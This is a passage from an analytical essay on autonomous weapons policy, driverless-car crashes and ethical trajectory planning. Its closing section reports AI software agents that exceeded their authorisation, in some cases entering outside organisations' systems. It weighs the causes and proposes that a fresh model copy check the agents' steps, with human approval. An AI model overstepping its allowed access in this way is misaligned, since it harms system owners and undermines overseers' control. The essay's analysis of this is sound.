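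The duty to take precautions could count for or against autonomous weapons. The ICRC says that it may oblige an attacker to choose a weapon that allows human intervention, where this is feasible and would reduce civilian harm. By the same reasoning, it could oblige an attacker to choose an autonomous weapon if that would kill fewer civilians than the alternatives. Public evidence is not yet enough to establish which kind of weapon would kill fewer. A fair comparison would need the number of attacks by each kind, the number that hit civilians, and some assurance that the missions were equally difficult.

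### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical difficulty

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has a programme called *ASIMOV* that aims to develop numerical benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to act ethically in it. The programme does not build weapons or write their algorithms.

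DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. They are building software that generates many variations of a scenario and makes them progressively harder. CoVar has proposed representing each scenario and the commander's intent as a network of linked facts, then calculating a difficulty rating from it.

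A rating of this kind would be useful because a single score can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a system decides correctly in 96% of easy scenarios and 36% of hard ones. On a test with 900 easy scenarios and 100 hard ones, it scores 90%. On a mission where half the situations are hard, it would be right only 66% of the time. A commander who knew the system's accuracy on easy and hard scenarios separately could restrict it to easy missions.

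However, an ethically easy scenario can be very hard to sense correctly. The Patriot crew faced an ethically easy scenario, since hardly anyone would object to a crew destroying a missile that was about to kill them. If ASIMOV's ratings measured only the moral dilemma, that night would rank near the bottom of the scale. The ratings would also have to include how likely the system is to misidentify an object.

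It is also unclear who should decide which actions are ethical. DARPA refers to "military operational values", the principles that guide personnel during operations, and makes following the commander's intent a key part of the work. A system could then score well by carrying out a commander's bad intent, unless the benchmark also tests whether it refuses unlawful orders.

T. J. Klausutis, who manages the programme, called it "wildly aspirational" and said that DARPA did not know whether its aim was possible. DARPA's announcement and programme description are evidence that the US military considers the measurement worth attempting, but they give no results.

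### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials in a memorandum on AI strategy to put the phrase "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts. This brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. Anthropic was already supplying the military but would not permit Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

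Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the refusal in a statement on 26 February. He called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracies, and said fully autonomous ones might also prove critical. But he said today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would put American troops and civilians at risk. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

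Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said is illegal, and did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. When the Pentagon's deadline passed without an agreement, Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

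Neither side's statement gave a failure rate for any model in any weapon, so the exchange is not evidence of how reliable such weapons would be. Anthropic knows its own models in detail, and a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate their weaknesses to a large customer, although doing so may gain it a reputation for caution. The Pentagon argued that elected governments and the law, not a supplier, should decide how armed forces fight. Someone could accept that argument about authority and still think Claude was unfit for the job.

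Amodei's objection is also different from Hinds's. His would disappear if tests showed that the models were reliable enough, while hers would remain.

The two sides may have meant different things by autonomy. By the usual definition, a weapon can be autonomous even if a soldier switches it on, which is a kind of human involvement. Parnell's statement might therefore allow weapons that Amodei wanted to exclude. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

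### American policy on autonomy in weapons

The Pentagon's definitions are in Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in 2012, and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many autonomous weapons also need an additional review by senior officials.

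Some weapons are exempt from that review, including supervised systems that defend staffed bases against sudden attacks by missiles and other objects, a role close to the Patriot's. The exemption makes sense because such defences must act quickly, but the Tornado case shows that a defensive purpose and a human supervisor don't make a weapon safe.

DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review, so outsiders can't tell how well it works.

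On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. This is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. The memorandum also tells agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Depending on how officials read that phrase, a supplier that refuses to allow certain uses because its product is unreliable could lose its contract.

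Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the Pentagon how it would protect troops and civilians under a rapid revision of its policy. His office quotes the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and says he warned against shortening tests or curtailing human judgement. There is a good argument for annual reviews, because software changes faster than the policy, which dates from 2023. But even with a deadline, thousands of realistic trials are still needed to rule out rare violations.

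The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, though it could have completed one without announcing it.

The Pentagon has moved faster on organisation. On 30 September, Hegseth ordered officials to prepare for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, in an effort called Project Agincourt. The Army also wants to speed up the fielding of several autonomous systems, including weapons and combat vehicles, by the 2028 fiscal year (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). An internal memo then set near-term deadlines for the new command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

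### Two more years in Geneva

International rules are developing more slowly. States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. By summer 2026, a group of government experts had drafted elements of a possible agreement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a binding treaty. In October, 163 states voted for negotiations on an instrument in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

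The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. They decide by consensus, so even a large majority could not outvote the rest. Russia delayed the start by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, KPBS reports. Both opposed binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop".

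Delegates reached the compromise early on 21 November. It gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force. The instrument could become a binding protocol or remain voluntary. According to A News, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding agreement was "still open". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign that commissioned the 28-country poll, called the mandate "watered-down".

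Existing law, including the ban on indiscriminate weapons, continues to apply in the meantime, but states have not agreed on which autonomous weapons the ban covers. If the experts adopt the ICRC's approach, they will have to decide how well a commander must be able to predict a weapon's effects for the prediction to be "sufficient", and how to test for that.

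## Unarmed systems in service

The public record of autonomous weapons is too thin to show how often they fail, but the record of driverless cars is much better. US regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, public agencies investigate some of those crashes, and researchers can compare the cars with human drivers.

### A pedestrian the software never recognised

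On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

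| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
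| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software used an object's type and past movement to predict where it would go. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the record of that object's movement, so it never detected that the woman was walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Once the software predicted a collision, it held off braking for one second. Uber had designed it to do this because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Uber had also ruled out hard braking that would only soften a collision and not prevent it. The car sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left and was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her. If it had braked at the software's maximum force from the moment it predicted the collision, it would have hit her at roughly 17 mph.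 (This ignores brake delay and the software's limit on how suddenly it could brake.)

The NTSB found that the employee's distraction was the probable cause of the crash and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to it. She had looked down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact.

Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the companies thought the two systems would interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Even so, Volvo's system, an implicit ethical agent, would probably have done better than the far more elaborate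 software that replaced it. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019).

A moral reasoner in the car would have had little relevant information, because the software's description of the scene never included a pedestrian. There is good reason to slow down when an object's classification keeps changing from vehicle to unknown, but a program needs only a sensible treatment of uncertainty to do that. The engineers made the clearest moral decision when they accepted more risk to pedestrians in exchange for fewer false alarms.

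### A safety manoeuvre that injured someone

The Cruise accident began with a human driver. On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) released a report by its lawyers and a technical analysis by the consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines their timelines:

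1. The woman crossed the taxi's lane. The software predicted that she would be clear in time, and the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in the lane.
2. She stopped in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic. The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it checked only for collisions with the taxi.
3. The Nissan hit her. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her, which left just enough time to avoid her by braking at once. The software ordered braking about half a second later.
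4. At the moment of impact, only her raised leg was in view of the relevant sensors. The software placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side collision, for which its programmed response was to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.
5. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map hid this. It moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping.
6. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, until her body made a wheel slip and the software stopped the car. Without that, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

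Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. Koopman is more critical of how the taxi drove before the impact. He points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crossing.

| Stage | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | No provision for people crossing away from a crossing, and no hard braking just to soften a collision | Pull over after a side collision without waiting for a person to check |
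| Perception | Changing classifications and lost records of movement | A person in the wrong place, and a wrong map |
| Judgement | Carrying on at about 44 mph while the classification kept changing | The right response to a side collision, which this was not |
| Execution | No fault found | No fault found |
| Human backup | Looking towards her phone | Connected after the taxi had begun to pull over |

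A moral reasoner that received the report of a side collision would have had good reason to clear the road. Koopman thinks Cruise should at least have required a simpler safeguard, keeping the taxi still after any collision with a possible pedestrian until a person had looked at the video. But stopping can also cause trouble. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, froze and blocked other cars when a power failure put out San Francisco's traffic lights.

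The public record also depends on what companies disclose. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October, but nobody pointed it out at the first meetings with regulators. Cruise tried to show a video instead, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. The lawyers did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive anyone, although they did not interview the officials. California suspended the company's permit on 24 October.

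### How often driverless cars crash

Two accidents can't show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. The best evidence is about Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises research by Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company. Over 7.1 million miles with no human driver, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than the benchmark for human drivers, and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. In a later comparison covering 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

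Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars also led to 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers did, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with human drivers in the latest cars, many of which have automatic braking and similar aids, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer equipment explains little of the difference. These were liability claims, however, so they are a better measure of the crashes Waymo had to pay for than of all the crashes its cars were in.

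The percentages are less certain for rare outcomes. Suppose driverless cars had 10 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 50. That is an 80% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 90%. If the figures were 1 and 5, the reduction would still be 80%, but the interval would run from an 11% increase to a reduction of over 99%. Deaths are rarer still. Waymo reached 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, and even if nobody had died, that would have been less than the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

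These studies measure the driving system as a whole. None compares the same car with and without moral reasoning, so they can't show how much such reasoning would add.

### Stopping for school buses

An autonomous fleet with a low crash rate can still repeatedly break a simple rule. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it near students who were getting off, according to documents from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The federal regulator opened an investigation in October 2025. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 violations, including one in which a car set off while a student was crossing.

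Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December because, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped or was stopping for a bus could set off again while the bus was still signalling. In these cases the software had recognised that the car should stop but let it go too soon, either because it misread the signals or because its rule for when to go was faulty, and neither error involves a moral dilemma.

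The violations in Austin continued after the update, although the cars share their software and one correction should repair them all. There had been 23 by late January, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). In one, on 12 January, a car stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Referring doubtful cases to a person is usually a sensible safeguard, but it fails when the person answers wrongly.

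In November 2026, the regulator began examining whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The company says that its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week and handle them better than human drivers do. This may be true, but a failure rate can't be calculated from a national count of encounters and a count of violations from two school districts.

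Another recall in 2026 covered software that could let cars enter closed motorway construction zones and continue at speed. NHTSA records show that Waymo restricted motorway driving while it worked on a fix. The restriction made the cars safer without changing how their software made decisions.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 is harder to judge. A Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near her school, and she had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. At 6 mph, a car has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph. But NHTSA noted when it opened its investigation that there were double-parked cars, other children and a crossing guard nearby, and a careful person might already have been driving more slowly. Waymo's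 comparison doesn't account for this, because it starts with both drivers in the same situation.

### Sharing out risk

Slowing down near a school makes children safer but delays passengers, so any driving program has to balance safety against travel time. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) aimed to make that balance explicit and fair. At each step, their planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one poses to each road user. It rules out paths above a maximum acceptable risk unless there is no alternative, then takes the path with the lowest value on its cost function.

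Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner estimates harm from the speeds, the masses, the angle of impact and the area hit, and ignores age and sex, unlike the Moral Machine experiment. The cost of a path's risk is

*J* = *w*_B *J*_B + *w*_E *J*_E + *w*_M *J*_M − *w*_B *J*_R

- *J*_B is the average risk to all road users.
- *J*_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
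- *J*_M is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ.
- *J*_R is a discount for road users who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

The weights *w* determine how much each principle counts. On ordinary paths, the planner also adds costs for delay and discomfort.

Suppose a driverless car must pass between a cyclist and an oncoming car. If it keeps near the cyclist, it has a 2% chance of hitting her, with a harm of 0.5 to her and none to anyone else, so her risk is 0.010. If it keeps near the oncoming car, it has a 4% chance of a collision, with a harm of 0.15 to the people in each car, so each car's risk is 0.006. Nobody is at fault, the weights are all 1, and γ is 10. (All these figures are invented.)

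| Cost in thousandths | Near the cyclist | Near the oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Inequality of risk | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Greatest harm | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 11.0 | 8.0 |

A program that minimised total risk would keep near the cyclist. So would one that protected only its own passengers, because they would face no risk there. The ethical planner keeps near the oncoming car, mainly because the other path puts all the risk on one person. But if the chance of hitting the oncoming car is really 6%, two percentage points higher than predicted, the second total should be 12.0 and the planner has picked the wrong path by its own standard.

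An error in the formula can do the same. The discount for responsibility is not supposed to make the car favour endangering anyone, but the preprint's formula seems to omit a division by the number of road users. If the cyclist has a responsibility of 0.5, the discount should be 1.7 thousandths and the car's choice should stay the same. Without the division, the discount is 5.0 thousandths, the first total falls to 6.0, and the car steers towards her. The program may well be correct, but anyone who used the printed formula to predict its choices could get them wrong.

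Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, with equal weights and without the responsibility discount. They compared it with a selfish planner and with a standard one that ignored risk. The highest estimated risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while those to the car's occupants were similar. However, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about the same harm in the simulated accidents with both planners. There were few accidents, so this doesn't show that the ethical planner fails to protect them. But the lower estimated risks are weak evidence that it succeeds, because it was built to minimise those estimates.

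The researchers released their code, but there appears to be no public evidence that any robotaxi company uses the planner. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes another planner, which can switch between minimising risk from different road users' perspectives. Both planners still depend on perception. In Tempe, the software predicted for most of the car's approach that Herzberg would stay out of its path, so a planner that weighed risk using those predictions would have assigned her a risk close to zero.

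### Software agents that exceed their authority

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their software agents had gone beyond what people had authorised, in some cases on the systems of outside organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded similar behaviour in simulated tests.

The agents probably had the relevant moral knowledge. If asked, a current language model would almost certainly answer that nobody should enter another organisation's systems without permission. Snoswell and colleagues found that models understand more about moral reasons than their behaviour reflects. An agent working on a task may never consider whether a step is permitted, or may recognise that it isn't and take it anyway.

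Anthropic's incidents could have a different cause. They happened in evaluations that people had set up incorrectly, so the agents may have had wrong information about which systems belonged to the test. That would be a fault of requirement or perception, like a wrong map in a car.

Investigators could help distinguish these explanations by giving the agent's records to a fresh copy of the model and asking whether the disputed step is authorised. If the answer is yes, the instructions or the facts were probably at fault.

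Suppose an agent oversteps in 10 tasks out of 1,000, and the fresh copy recognises eight of the ten as unauthorised. Teaching the model more about right and wrong could then prevent at most about two of these oversteps, while making the agent wait for human approval whenever the copy objects could prevent up to eight. If the copy also objected to 2% of the harmless tasks, people would have to review about 20 more tasks. In this example, moral reasoning makes the agent more reliable only because a separate mechanism can stop it from acting.

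The real failure rates are unknown, since they can't be calculated from disclosed incidents unless the company also counts the tasks that went well. Until better figures exist, it is safer to withhold access that an agent doesn't need. This protection doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, but a capable agent may find gaps in it, and the agent still needs some access to do its job.
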